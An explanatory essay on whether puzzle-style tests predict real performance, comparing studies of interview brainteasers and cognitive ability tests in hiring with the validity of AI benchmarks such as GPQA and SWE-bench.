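# Do puzzle-style tests predict real-world competence in AI as poorly as they do in hiring?

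## What it means for a test to predict performance

Employers use short tests to decide whom to hire, and AI developers use them to compare models. In both settings, many of the tests look nothing like the work. A company hiring an engineer might ask applicants to estimate the number of petrol stations in France, and the developer of a language model might publish the share of multiple-choice physics questions the model answered correctly. The results matter mainly because people treat them as a sign of how well the applicant or model will do real work.

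Psychologists have spent decades checking whether job applicants' test scores predict their performance at work, and interview puzzles have earned a poor reputation. It is less clear whether the puzzles and exam questions that developers set for AI deserve the same reputation, because AI systems differ from human applicants and the people reading their scores often want to know different things than employers do.

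The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advises federal agencies on hiring. OPM's *Assessment and Selection* ranks how accurately scores predict job performance as the most important characteristic of any assessment tool, mostly because of the harm a bad hire can do. A manager loses time to training and counselling, colleagues correct or redo the work, and some mistakes lead to accidents, absenteeism and staff turnover.

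AI scores now inform decisions of a similar size. Buyers use them to choose models, and forecasters extrapolate from them to guess when AI will be able to do which jobs. Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists benchmarks among the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a status that brings extra legal duties. *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes doing this by condensing the scores from many existing benchmarks into a compact measure of capability and using it to identify the models of concern. The proposal works only if benchmark scores predict something outside the benchmarks. The Act's drafters also accepted that a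 model's full range of capabilities may become clear only after release, just as employers learn whether a test worked only after they have acted on it.

### Tests, outcomes and work samples

A puzzle-style test poses one or more short, self-contained problems that have checkable answers and bear little resemblance to the work the test is meant to predict. An example from hiring is the petrol-station question, which interviewers would call a brainteaser. An example from AI is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. The label "puzzle-style" refers to a test's form, however difficult the test is. A GPQA question can be too hard for most educated people and still be unlike anything a chemist does on an ordinary working day.

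The outcome measure, which psychologists call the criterion, is the record of real performance that the test should predict. In hiring, it is very often a supervisor's rating of the employee months or years after the hire. For an AI model that writes software, it could be the share of its proposed code changes that the project's maintainers accept.

A work sample has the candidate do a piece of the job itself. OPM's *Work Samples and Simulations* gives the example of an applicant for an administrative post who transcribes an internal memo on a word processor while an assessor counts the errors. The nearest AI equivalent for programming is SWE-bench, a benchmark that draws on bug reports from real software projects. According to *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), SWE-bench tasks all involve reading the bug report, locating the code, editing it, and testing the change. Programmers do this every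 week, along with much else. A work sample's resemblance to the job is a reason to expect it to predict performance well, but the resemblance doesn't prove that it will.

Predictive validity is how closely test scores correlate with an outcome measure. To find it in hiring, a researcher can test a group of applicants, wait a year, and compare the scores of those who got the job with their supervisors' ratings. *Measurement Without Validity*, a 2026 paper on the evaluation of AI agents, applies the same idea to AI, defining predictive validity as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. A researcher could, for instance, compare twenty models' GPQA scores with how often professional chemists accept the models' work.

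Testing whether a benchmark predicts real-world performance is harder than comparing benchmarks with one another, because someone has to collect the outcomes. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), for example, tests how well other benchmarks in a collection predict benchmarks of economically useful work, but it uses no outside record of performance. Such results are useful, but they are not evidence of predictive validity in the hiring psychologist's sense. Two reasoning tests could rank a group of applicants identically and both be useless for choosing accountants. Many benchmarks are also published with little checking. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only about half came with a justification that the benchmark measures what it should, and that 16% used statistical tests to compare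 models.

### What a correlation is worth

Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a straight-line rule based on the test score does not help predict the outcome, and at 1 it predicts the outcome exactly. Values in between are hard to interpret, partly because r is not a percentage, so an r of 0.3 does not mean 30% of anything.

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, worked out a translation into plain probability. Suppose that test scores and job performance both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and jointly so. The chance that a candidate lands in the top half on both is then 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Half of all candidates are in the top half on the test, so dividing by one half gives the chance that a candidate from the top half on the test is also in the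 top half on the job:

0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

With no correlation this is 50%. It rises to 53% at r = 0.1, 60% at r = 0.3, 67% at r = 0.5 and 80% at r = 0.8. Wuensch (2015) explains another way to read these figures in *CL*, a set of teaching notes, using old data on the heights of fathers and sons. The correlation between their heights is 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. Likewise, at r = 0.3, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker 60% of the time.

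A modest correlation is a weak basis for judging one person, but it can still be worth money to a large employer. A firm that hires 1,000 people from the top half on a test with such a correlation can expect about 600 of them to be above the applicant average at the job, compared with 500 if it hired at random. A company that picks a single AI model and uses it for everything can't average over many choices, so a modest correlation gives it less assurance.

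### Noisy outcome measures

A test can look like a worse predictor than it is when job performance is measured poorly. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, describes the goal of a hiring study as estimating the correlation, among applicants, between test scores and job performance measured without error. In practice, studies use supervisors' ratings, and supervisors disagree. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate only moderately, much of each rating reflects the rater rather than the employee, and no test taken at the application stage could have predicted that part.

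The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the outcome measure's reliability, which here is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pools 132 samples and estimates that reliability at 0.65 overall, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. A test whose true correlation with performance is 0.50 would therefore have an observed correlation of 0.50 × √0.65, or about 0.40, in a typical study. Researchers had long used a lower reliability of about 0.52, the figure cited in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, which would make the observed correlation 0.36.

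The same problem arises in AI studies whenever the outcome is somebody's judgment, since two maintainers may well disagree about whether a code change is good enough to accept. But a researcher can run a model on thousands of tasks and average the judgments, which no one can do with a new employee. Averaging removes only random error, however. If every judge prefers confident prose to correct prose, adding more judgments won't fix the bias, and the rule about square roots can't be used to detect it.

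### Range restriction

The other common reason for a low correlation is range restriction, which means the study compares candidates who are too much alike. This matters a great deal for AI because the models people most want to compare are usually the few at the top.

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, shows this with real scores. Among people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, the results correlate at 0.66. When only those with SAT scores above 1200 are kept, as in a study of students at a selective college, the correlation falls to 0.43. The tests are the same, but the remaining students differ less in ability, so chance and the quirks of each test account for a larger share of the differences in their scores.

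The drop is predictable. Put test scores and job scores on scales where the average is 0 and the spread (the standard deviation) is 1. The best guess at a candidate's job score is then r times the test score, and the scatter around that guess has a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only a group whose test scores have a smaller spread, u, so that u is the restricted spread divided by the full spread. The rule for guessing still holds and the scatter is as large as before. Job scores within the group vary by u²r² on account of the test and by 1 − r² on account of everything else. The correlation within the group is the part of the spread that goes with the test, ur, divided by the total spread:

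r' = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The derivation assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter at every test score. Real data meet those conditions only roughly. For the admission tests, u was 0.51, and the formula gives 0.41, compared with an actual figure of 0.43.

Researchers have observed a correlation of r = 0.79 among AI benchmarks. If a buyer looks only at leading models whose scores have three tenths of the full spread, then u = 0.3. This value is illustrative, not measured from any actual set of models. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.237, and the denominator is √((1 − r²) + u²r²) = √(0.376 + 0.056) = 0.657, so r' is about 0.36. In Dunlap's terms, the higher scorer of two models would also do better on the other measure about 79% of the time across the whole field, but about 62% of the time within the leading group. An employer who hires the top half on a test reduces the spread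 less, to 0.60 of its full value by the calculation of Sackett and colleagues, and the same correlation of 0.79 would then fall to 0.61.

Hiring researchers often correct the lower number for range restriction to recover the figure for all applicants, although Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, and Sackett's group disagree about when they should. The lower number does not show that the test is bad, but it is the relevant one for anybody choosing within the narrow group. The test is therefore a weak guide for a company choosing among the current top four models, but a better one for a forecaster comparing this year's models with those of three years ago, because those models span a wide range. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports a similar pattern: shortened versions of a benchmark rank two models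 in the same order as the full version more often when the models are far apart.

In the extreme case, a benchmark becomes saturated when top models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them. MNIST, a classic test of recognising handwritten digits, became saturated when the best methods reached about 99.87% accuracy.

Range restriction does not explain every weak result. Under the formula, it can shrink a positive correlation towards zero but cannot make it negative, and some correlations do turn negative. Sha and Zhao compared models' scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over short stories. Across 4,576 models the scores correlate at about +0.5, but within a subset of 188 mostly well-known models the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes in the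 two groups, but the negative relation within the subset persists even after they control for size. They suspect that the subset's over-representation of well-known models, or differences in how developers trained the models, also contributed. A correlation depends on the set of candidates as well as the test, so one that held for last year's models might not hold for a new kind.

### Three claims that a score might support

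So far the question has been whether higher scorers do better. People who cite test scores often mean something else, so it helps to distinguish three claims.

Saying that a test predicts performance can mean three things. The ranking claim is that candidates who score higher on the test also perform better. The level claim is that a given score shows that a candidate can do a task or job to an acceptable standard. The third claim is that candidates with higher scores do more useful work, which is what someone paying for a better model or applicant hopes for.

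Correlation is evidence only for the ranking claim. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on an exam and complete 4%, 6% and 8% of an accountant's tasks to an acceptable standard, the correlation between exam and job performance is exactly 1, the highest possible value. Yet none of the models can do the job, and a reader who took the score of 90 as a sign of near-competence would be badly wrong. Correlation doesn't depend on the units or starting points of either scale, so subtracting 50 points from every model's job performance would leave it unchanged.

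The claim about useful work can fail even where the level claim holds. If the relationship is linear, a candidate one standard deviation above average on the test should be r standard deviations above average on the job, but the value of that difference depends on how much job performance varies. If everyone in a role produces about the same amount, even an excellent test adds little. Output also depends on the other steps in the work. A model may draft reports twice as well as its predecessor while the office finishes no more of them, because a manager still has to read each one and reading was already the slowest step.

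In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, much like psychological tests, and argue that a score supports a conclusion only in combination with further assumptions. They propose stating the intended conclusion first, listing what would have to be true for the score to support it, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Much confusion comes from skipping the first step. Anka Reuel gives an example in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on the quality of benchmarks. Anthropic reported a GPQA score of 87% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. One reader might take that at face value, another might conclude that the model can write a research paper, and a third that it can help with high-school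 homework. Very different things would have to be true for each conclusion to hold, but all three rest on the same 448 multiple-choice questions.

There is some evidence that the ranking claim is the safer one in AI. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, reports that image-recognition models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of frogs, trucks and eight other classes, as on the much bigger ImageNet collection. Researchers also built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web material, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar data sets. All of these tests involve labelling pictures, however, so the rankings may not hold when the models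 are used in a job.

Even that much stability is in doubt for language models. Developers train them on vast amounts of web text, so one model may have had far more practice than another on material resembling the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they are meant to test similar skills. They find that the rankings agree more closely if every model gets the same extra training for a benchmark before being scored. However, the rankings then reflect each model's potential after further training rather than its performance as a customer would buy it.

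An employer can often get by with a ranking of applicants, because the post has to go to somebody. More importantly, human applicants bring many abilities that no one tests. A person who does well on an abstract reasoning test can almost certainly also follow a conversation, remember on Thursday what the manager asked for on Monday, and notice that a file is missing and ask about it. The test only has to separate people who already share these abilities, and training can supply much of what they still lack. OPM cautions that work samples may not suit jobs where the employer will teach the tasks after hiring, which makes sense if promising applicants usually reach the standard in the end. A ranking is not enough for jobs such as airline pilot, where even the best applicant may not be good enough, so licences and minimum standards are used to establish that applicants reach the required level.

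AI models do not come with the same guarantee. People who can answer doctoral-level chemistry questions can also keep track of a week's work, so reliably that nobody thinks to test for both. A developer could build a model that can do the first but not the second, and its score on the chemistry questions would not reveal the gap. Each ordinary ability that an employer takes for granted in people therefore needs its own evidence in a model. For the same reason, forecasts about AI and jobs need the level claim as well as the ranking claim. A prediction that AI will do accountants' work by a certain year is a prediction that it will reach a standard, and knowing that next year's model will beat this year's does not settle whether it will. A buyer who has already decided to use AI for a task and only wants to know which of four models to pay for is closer to the employer's position, and a trustworthy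 ranking may be enough.

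## Google's brainteasers and the studies of puzzle interviews

Brainteasers probably have the worst reputation of any hiring test, and much of that reputation comes from one newspaper interview that Google's head of personnel gave in 2013. The published research is more limited than the reputation suggests. Psychologists have studied how people react to the questions and who likes to ask them, but apparently not whether people who answer them well do better work.

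Puzzle interviews are job interviews built around brainteasers, such as why manhole covers are round or how many barbershops there are in San Francisco. Microsoft popularised them in the 1990s, according to *Why Are Manhole Covers Round?* (Wright, Sablynski and colleagues, 2012). Google began using brainteasers in its first recruiting campaign in 2004, according to Publishers Weekly's review of William Poundstone's book *Are You Smart Enough to Work at Google?* By 2012 the questions were especially popular in technology and finance, according to a San Francisco State University press release, *Companies should use caution when using unpopular puzzle interviews* (2012).

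According to Friedrich and Cianciolo (2015), in *Here's What You Need to Know*, employers used brainteasers to see how original and well analysed an applicant's thinking was, and so to hire creative people who would perform well. Some employers also used them because they seemed harder to prepare for than ordinary interview questions, whose "right" answers applicants had learned from career websites.

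### What Google said it had found

In June 2013, Laszlo Bock, then Google's senior vice president of people operations, told The New York Times that Google had found brainteasers to be "a complete waste of time" (Bryant, 2013, *In Head-Hunting, Big Data May Not Be Such a Big Deal*). He said they predicted nothing and served mainly to make the interviewer feel smart. He recommended structured interviews instead, with a consistent scoring guide and questions about problems the applicant had solved.

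Bock gave no figures for brainteasers. The large study he described earlier in the conversation covered interviewers' scores in general, whatever questions they had asked. Google compared the scores from tens of thousands of interviews with how the candidates went on to perform and found "zero relationship", except for one interviewer who only saw candidates for a very specialised area in which he was the leading expert. Taken at face value, this result counts as much against an interviewer who asked about past projects as against one who asked about golf balls, so it gives no reason to single out brainteasers.

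Google never published the analysis behind Bock's remark, so outsiders don't know how many interviews included a brainteaser, whether interviewers scored the answers separately, how Google measured performance, or what the correlation was. The remark could describe a carefully measured correlation of zero, which would be strong evidence, or a general impression among personnel staff, which would be much weaker.

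Bock was slightly more cautious later, writing in *Here's Google's Secret to Hiring the Best People*, a 2015 excerpt from his book, that brainteasers and business case questions have "little if any ability" to predict performance. He also conceded that some Google managers might still be asking them (Dice, 2015). By then, the company had moved to work samples and structured interviews, which its own research supported.

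Bock's remark still deserves some weight, because Google had far more data than most employers and he was criticising a practice for which his own company was famous. But others have since cited it as though it were a published result. For example, Yeung, an organisational psychologist, quotes Bock to support the statement that "employer data" count against brainteasers.

Another problem with any such finding is that Google could observe the job performance only of people it had hired. The psychologists Chabris and Wai (2014) raised this problem in *Hire like Google?* against another of Bock's claims, that college grades and test scores were worthless as predictors except, slightly, for new graduates. They compared Google's staff to players in the NBA, the top American basketball league, where height explains little about who scores most because nearly everyone is very tall. Similarly, most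 of Google's employees had attended selective colleges, which had already filtered them on grades and test scores.

This problem, called range restriction, could also apply to brainteasers if Google rejected the applicants who gave the worst answers. Its effect would depend on how heavily interviewers relied on the answers, which Google has not disclosed.

### What the psychologists measured

Published studies could in principle fill the gap that Google left. Three are especially relevant, and they deal with different questions.

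*Puzzle interviews* (Honer, Wright and Sablynski, 2007) addressed what these interviews measure. This matters because a puzzle could predict job performance if it draws on reasoning ability, but not if it mostly detects whether the applicant has heard it before. The matter was still unsettled in 2012, when Chris Wright, one of the three researchers, told the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress that there was a "question hanging out there" about whether the puzzles measure anything. He thought people generally took them to measure something broad like intelligence, and said an IQ test would do that better.

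In the 2012 study, Wright and his colleagues examined how people react to puzzle interviews. They had 360 participants, mostly undergraduates at San Francisco State, watch a video of a mock job interview. Some saw a puzzle interview, with questions such as how to weigh a jet plane without scales. Others saw a behavioural interview, in which the applicant described past work. The researchers also varied the job among four, including software engineer and financial analyst. Viewers rated the puzzle interview significantly lower on several measures, and generally thought it unfair and unrelated to the job. The result was consistent across all four jobs.

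The viewers nevertheless thought that the applicant performed better in the puzzle interview. Wright's explanation was that the questions seemed so odd that a composed and fairly decent answer impressed people. If interviewers react the same way, they could overrate applicants in puzzle interviews, although students watching a video are only a rough stand-in for interviewers. The dislike could also hurt an employer. Good applicants may avoid a company whose questions they distrust, and an applicant rejected over a question with no visible link to the job might sue.

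In a 2018 paper, Scott Highhouse, Christopher Nye and Don Zhang asked 736 working adults how appropriate a range of traditional, behavioural and brainteaser questions were for an interview, and had them complete personality questionnaires, according to PsyPost's *Narcissism and sadism predict likelihood of using 'brainteaser' questions* (2019). Those who rated brainteasers as more appropriate tended to be more narcissistic, more sadistic and less socially competent, and to trust intuition more when hiring. The researchers found the same pattern among 496 people who had made a final hiring decision.

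Highhouse concluded that brainteasers give little information about the applicant's suitability but "considerable information about the callousness of the interviewer". His survey bears only on the claim about interviewers, and it shows only a tendency. Yeung describes narcissistic and sadistic interviewers as "somewhat" more likely to choose the questions. Participants also judged a list of questions rather than conducting interviews. More importantly, a question can appeal to unpleasant people and still predict performance.

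None of the three studies tested job performance. The 2007 study examined what the interviews measure, the applicant in Wright's videos was not going to start a job, and Highhouse's survey involved no applicants. No other published study seems to have scored applicants' answers to brainteasers and compared the scores with their later work. The publisher's announcement of Highhouse's paper, which Medical Xpress carried as *Study reveals 'dark motives' behind brain teaser questions in job interviews* (2018), refers to the questions' "known lack of validity and reliability", which goes too far because their predictive validity is unknown. The best reasons to expect it to be low come from how interviewers use the questions.

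### Do brainteasers measure reasoning?

A defender of brainteasers can point out that standard tests of reasoning ability predict job performance to some degree. An applicant who estimates the number of barbershops in San Francisco has to break an unfamiliar problem into parts, such as how many people live in the city, how often they get a haircut and how many haircuts a barber can give in a day. The applicant then has to choose plausible numbers, do the arithmetic and notice if the answer is absurd. Skill at this is probably at least somewhat related to reasoning ability. If so, brainteasers should have some of the predictive validity of reasoning tests, and Bock's statement that they don't predict anything would be too strong.

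I find no flaw in that argument as far as it goes.

 The difficulty is how little of the signal would survive an ordinary interview.

An interviewer has time for one or two puzzles, and luck plays a large part in so short a test. Suppose that applicants' scores on any two brainteasers correlate at 0.2, an invented but plausible figure. The reliability of the total score on k questions, meaning its expected correlation with the total on another k questions of the same kind, is then:

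0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

The reliability is 0.33 for two questions and 0.88 for thirty. Unreliable test scores, like unreliable supervisors' ratings, weaken a correlation by multiplying it by the square root of the reliability. If a perfectly reliable set of brainteasers would correlate with job performance at 0.30, two questions would correlate at about 0.17 and thirty at about 0.28. With two questions, the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better worker about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

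Loose scoring would reduce this further. Wright advises students that interviewers want to see how the applicant thinks and aren't looking for a right answer. One question in Wright's videos, about which of the 50 US states the applicant would remove, has no right answer. Without a scoring guide, two interviewers can hear the same reasoning and disagree about how good it was.

Even a puzzle that seems to have a solution can leave room for dispute. Big Think's *Study* reprints an old Google question about a pirate captain who must divide treasure among his crew and will die if fewer than half of them support his plan. Its answer is to split the treasure equally among the top 51% of the crew. But an applicant might assume that the next pirate in rank would take over, and that every pirate reasons perfectly and cares only about survival and gold. That applicant can argue that the captain should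 keep nearly everything and bribe about half the crew with a coin or two each. An interviewer who knows only one of these answers might fail an applicant who gives the other.

Applicants can also practise brainteasers, and Bock said that doing so improves their performance. Wright pointed out that websites had begun to coach job seekers for puzzles as they had for ordinary questions, but he found that graduating students very rarely knew about puzzle questions. Some applicants in a given year would therefore have practised while others had never seen a brainteaser, and an interviewer could mistake the effect of practice for a difference in ability.

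Defenders sometimes say the questions test poise rather than reasoning. Even if they do, interviewers would be judging poise from one or two answers, and rehearsed applicants would presumably look calmer.

The case against brainteasers applies only partly to AI. The first two problems come from the interview format rather than from puzzles themselves. A written reasoning test with thirty questions and an answer key largely avoids them, and so do most AI benchmarks, which can have hundreds of questions and fixed scoring rules. Rehearsal is harder to avoid because models train on so much web text.

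### Contest winners at Google

Programming contests are a more demanding kind of puzzle. Competitors write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit, and Jakub Pachocki, who won Google's own Code Jam contest in 2012, compared the problems to mathematics and logic puzzles. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) quotes Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, as saying in a talk that being a contest winner was "a negative factor for performing well on the job". He suggested that winners were used to producing a quick solution and moving on, and that people who took more care did better at the job.

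*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) gives a less striking account of the evidence. Bartholomew Furrow, who is not a neutral party because he was an engineering lead for Code Jam, writes that a Google team built a statistical model in the mid-2000s to find which features of employees went with good performance. The model gave a negative weight to having taken part in contests, and it labeled the winner of a major international contest the same as someone who had lost in a regional round. The model also had many overlapping features, which makes any single weight hard to interpret, because a negative weight may only be offsetting a positive one elsewhere.

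Norvig later withdrew the finding. He explained that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some that correlate with performance by chance, and can then make up a story to explain them.

The negative correlation may have been due to chance. But even if it was real among Google's employees, it could still have been a poor reason to avoid contest winners. Suppose a company has 1,000 applicants, half of whom have done well in contests. In each half, one in five applicants has an excellent record of finished projects. Everyone starts with a job rating of 1, contest success adds 1 point, and a strong project record adds 2. The company hires anyone who has at least one of the two strengths.

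| Applicant's strengths | Number | Job rating if hired | Hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 1 | No |
| Contest success only | 400 | 2 | Yes |
| Project record only | 100 | 3 | Yes |
| Both | 100 | 4 | Yes |

If all the applicants were hired, those with contest success would average 2.4 on the job and the rest 1.4. The correlation between contest success and job rating would be +0.53, making contests a very good test. Among the 600 people actually hired, those with contest success still average 2.4, but those without it average 3.0, and the correlation is −0.29. The correlation reverses because applicants without contest success were hired only if they had a strong project record. The company has no job ratings for the 400 applicants it didn't hire, which would have shown how useful contest success was.

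Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Unlike simple range restriction, it can reverse a correlation, because the company selects on a combination of strengths rather than on the test alone.

The negative correlation shows that the company gave contest success too much weight, treating it as equal to a project record that was worth twice as much. If it had hired only the 200 people with strong project records, those who also had contest success would have averaged 4 and the others 3, and the correlation would have been positive again. A simulation in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) shows the same effect with continuous scores. Contest skill and job performance correlated at almost 0.2 among employees when the simulated company hired perfectly, but the correlation turned negative when the company overweighted contests.

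Furrow believes that Google gave too much weight to contests in the early 2000s, and he cites his own case. Google took him on as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience.

Norvig described a more extreme case of selection to Peter Seibel for the 2009 book *Coders at Work*, in a passage that Pezely (2010) quotes in *Interviewing*. Google's interviewers scored candidates from one to four, and among the people it hired, a one from some interviewer was among the best signs of later success. Google rejected 99% of candidates who received a one. It hired the few others because another interviewer was impressed enough to fight for them, so the pattern doesn't mean that Google should have looked for people who did badly in interviews.

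Selection of this kind can also reduce a correlation to zero, so it might explain some of the "zero relationship" that Bock reported between interview scores and performance. To find out, Google would have had to hire some applicants regardless of their scores and see how they did.

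## Cognitive ability tests and the methods that predict better in hiring

Like brainteasers, standardised tests of cognitive ability pose short problems that look nothing like most jobs, but a typical test has an answer key and dozens of questions, on vocabulary, arithmetic, number series or rotated shapes. Researchers have also studied these tests far more thoroughly than brainteasers. People who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others. Psychologists attribute much of this correlation to a general factor, a single dimension underlying scores on many different tests, and call a person's standing on it general mental ability or cognitive ability.

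Researchers have compared scores on cognitive ability tests with job performance since the early twentieth century, in thousands of studies. The best-known summary, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), compared 19 hiring methods using 85 years of research. It estimated the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, the same as for structured interviews and slightly below the 0.54 for work samples. The correlation for handwriting analysis was 0.02. The paper still gave cognitive ability tests a special place because they are cheap, suit applicants who have never done the job, and predict better than any other method how much a new employee will learn.

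In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that 0.51 is far too high and that 0.31 is a better estimate. Their critics defend the old figure or a larger one. The two sides mostly accept the same raw correlations but disagree about how much to raise them to correct for flaws in the studies.

### How an observed correlation of 0.28 became 0.51

The 0.51 comes from John Hunter's earlier analysis for the US Department of Labor, which covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The employees had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which state employment offices used to steer jobseekers towards suitable work. The corrected correlation rose with the complexity of the job, from 0.23 for unskilled jobs to 0.40 for semi-skilled jobs, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity and 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs. Schmidt and Hunter used the figure for jobs of medium complexity,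 which made up 62% of US jobs.

Undoing the two standard corrections reduces the 0.51 to a raw correlation of about 0.28. The first correction adjusts for unreliable ratings by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, which Sackett's group also used, the result is 0.28/√0.60, or 0.36.

The second correction is for range restriction. Hunter estimated that the spread of test scores in a typical study was 0.67 of the spread among applicants. The formula for range restriction also works in reverse, with 1/0.67 in place of 0.67:

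r = (0.36/0.67) / √(1 − 0.36² + (0.36/0.67)²) = 0.50

This equals 0.51, apart from rounding. Both corrections are reasonable in principle, but the second accounts for nearly two thirds of the increase and depends entirely on the 0.67 figure.

Hunter had no applicant scores to calculate that number from, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs in his data and used the spread of their scores as the spread among applicants for any one job. The pooled spread was about 50% larger than the spread within the average study, which gave him a large correction.

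### The objection and the revised ranking

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain the objection for a general audience of psychologists, starting with the difference between predictive and concurrent studies. In a predictive study, the employer usually tests applicants, hires partly on the scores, and measures performance later. In a concurrent study, the researcher tests people who already work there. Hiring on the test can greatly reduce the spread of scores in a predictive study, but the staff in a concurrent study were hired on some other basis.

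Researchers who pool many studies rarely know how much range restriction each one has. They have generally taken the average from the studies that report it, which are mostly predictive, and applied that average to all of them. About 80% of the studies are concurrent, so the researchers applied a correction meant for a different design to most of the correlations.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a firm hired its staff on interviews, and interview scores correlate at r with scores on a test that it gives them later. A share r² of the variance in test scores goes along with the interview scores and shrinks when the firm selects on interviews. The rest stays as it was. If selection cuts the spread of interview scores to v times its original size, the spread of test scores falls to:

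u = √(1 − r²(1 − v²))

If a firm hires the top half of applicants by interview score, v is 0.60. If interview scores correlate at 0.5 with the test, u is 0.92, so the staff vary almost as much on the test as the applicants did. Even a firm that hired only the top tenth, with a v of 0.41, would need interview scores that correlated at about 0.81 with the test to reach Hunter's u of 0.67. Sackett and colleagues report that different hiring methods usually correlate below 0.50 with each other. They therefore recommend correcting for range restriction only when the researcher has credible information about its size, and otherwise accepting that the estimate may be slightly low.

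One reviewer of the 2022 paper asked why the group hadn't published it 40 years earlier. In an article from SIOP, the US professional society for workplace psychologists, Sackett calls the paper the most important of his career.

In the revised estimates below, empirically scored biographical data come from a questionnaire about an applicant's past, with points for answers that were associated with good performance in earlier groups. Assessment centres put candidates, mostly for management jobs, through simulated tasks. The standard deviation estimates how much the corrected correlation varies between settings, and the last column gives the value that the correlation falls below in about one setting in ten.

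| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Biographical data, empirically scored | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Assessment centres | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
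| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

Some of the changes come from newer data as well as dropped corrections. Sackett and colleagues have since raised their validity estimate for assessment centres to 0.33, the same as for work samples, because supervisors agree less when rating managers than when rating other staff, which calls for a larger correction for unreliable ratings.

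The ranking of the top few methods is less certain than the averages suggest. The average correlation for structured interviews is 0.04 higher than for biographical data, but it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. A cautious employer might prefer biographical data, whose 10th-percentile correlation is higher. Some of the variation probably comes from differences in quality. For instance, an older review of assessment centres found higher correlations when the assessors included both psychologists and managers. An employer who buys a structured interview therefore can't assume it will perform like the average one.

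The fall from 0.51 to 0.31 for cognitive ability also has two separate causes. Without a correction for range restriction, the raw 0.28 for medium-complexity jobs gives 0.36. The drop from 0.36 to 0.31 comes mainly from averaging over a wider mix of jobs, including simpler ones where the tests predict less. The dispute over range restriction therefore concerns about three quarters of the total difference.

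Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for converting these differences into output. The average gain in output per hire, compared with hiring at random, is the correlation times the standard deviation of output times the average test score of the people hired. The test score is measured in standard deviations above the applicant average. They put the standard deviation of output at 48% of average output for managers and professionals and at 19% for unskilled and semi-skilled workers. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, their average test score is 0.80. For managers and professionals, a correlation of 0.51 would raise output by 0.51 × 48% × 0.80, or about 20%, and a correlation of 0.31 would raise it by 12%. In an unskilled job, a correlation of 0.31 would raise output by only 5%. These figures assume that a correlation with supervisors' ratings would also hold for output,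 which may not be true.

### A lower estimate from recent studies

Hunter's data were at least 50 years old by 2022. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis Sackett also worked on, pools studies from this century and finds a corrected correlation of 0.22. An earlier version covered 113 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.23 after correction. At 0.23, cognitive ability drops from fifth to twelfth among the methods that Sackett and colleagues compared. At 0.22, the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better worker about 57% of the time, compared with 60% at 0.31 and 67% at 0.51.

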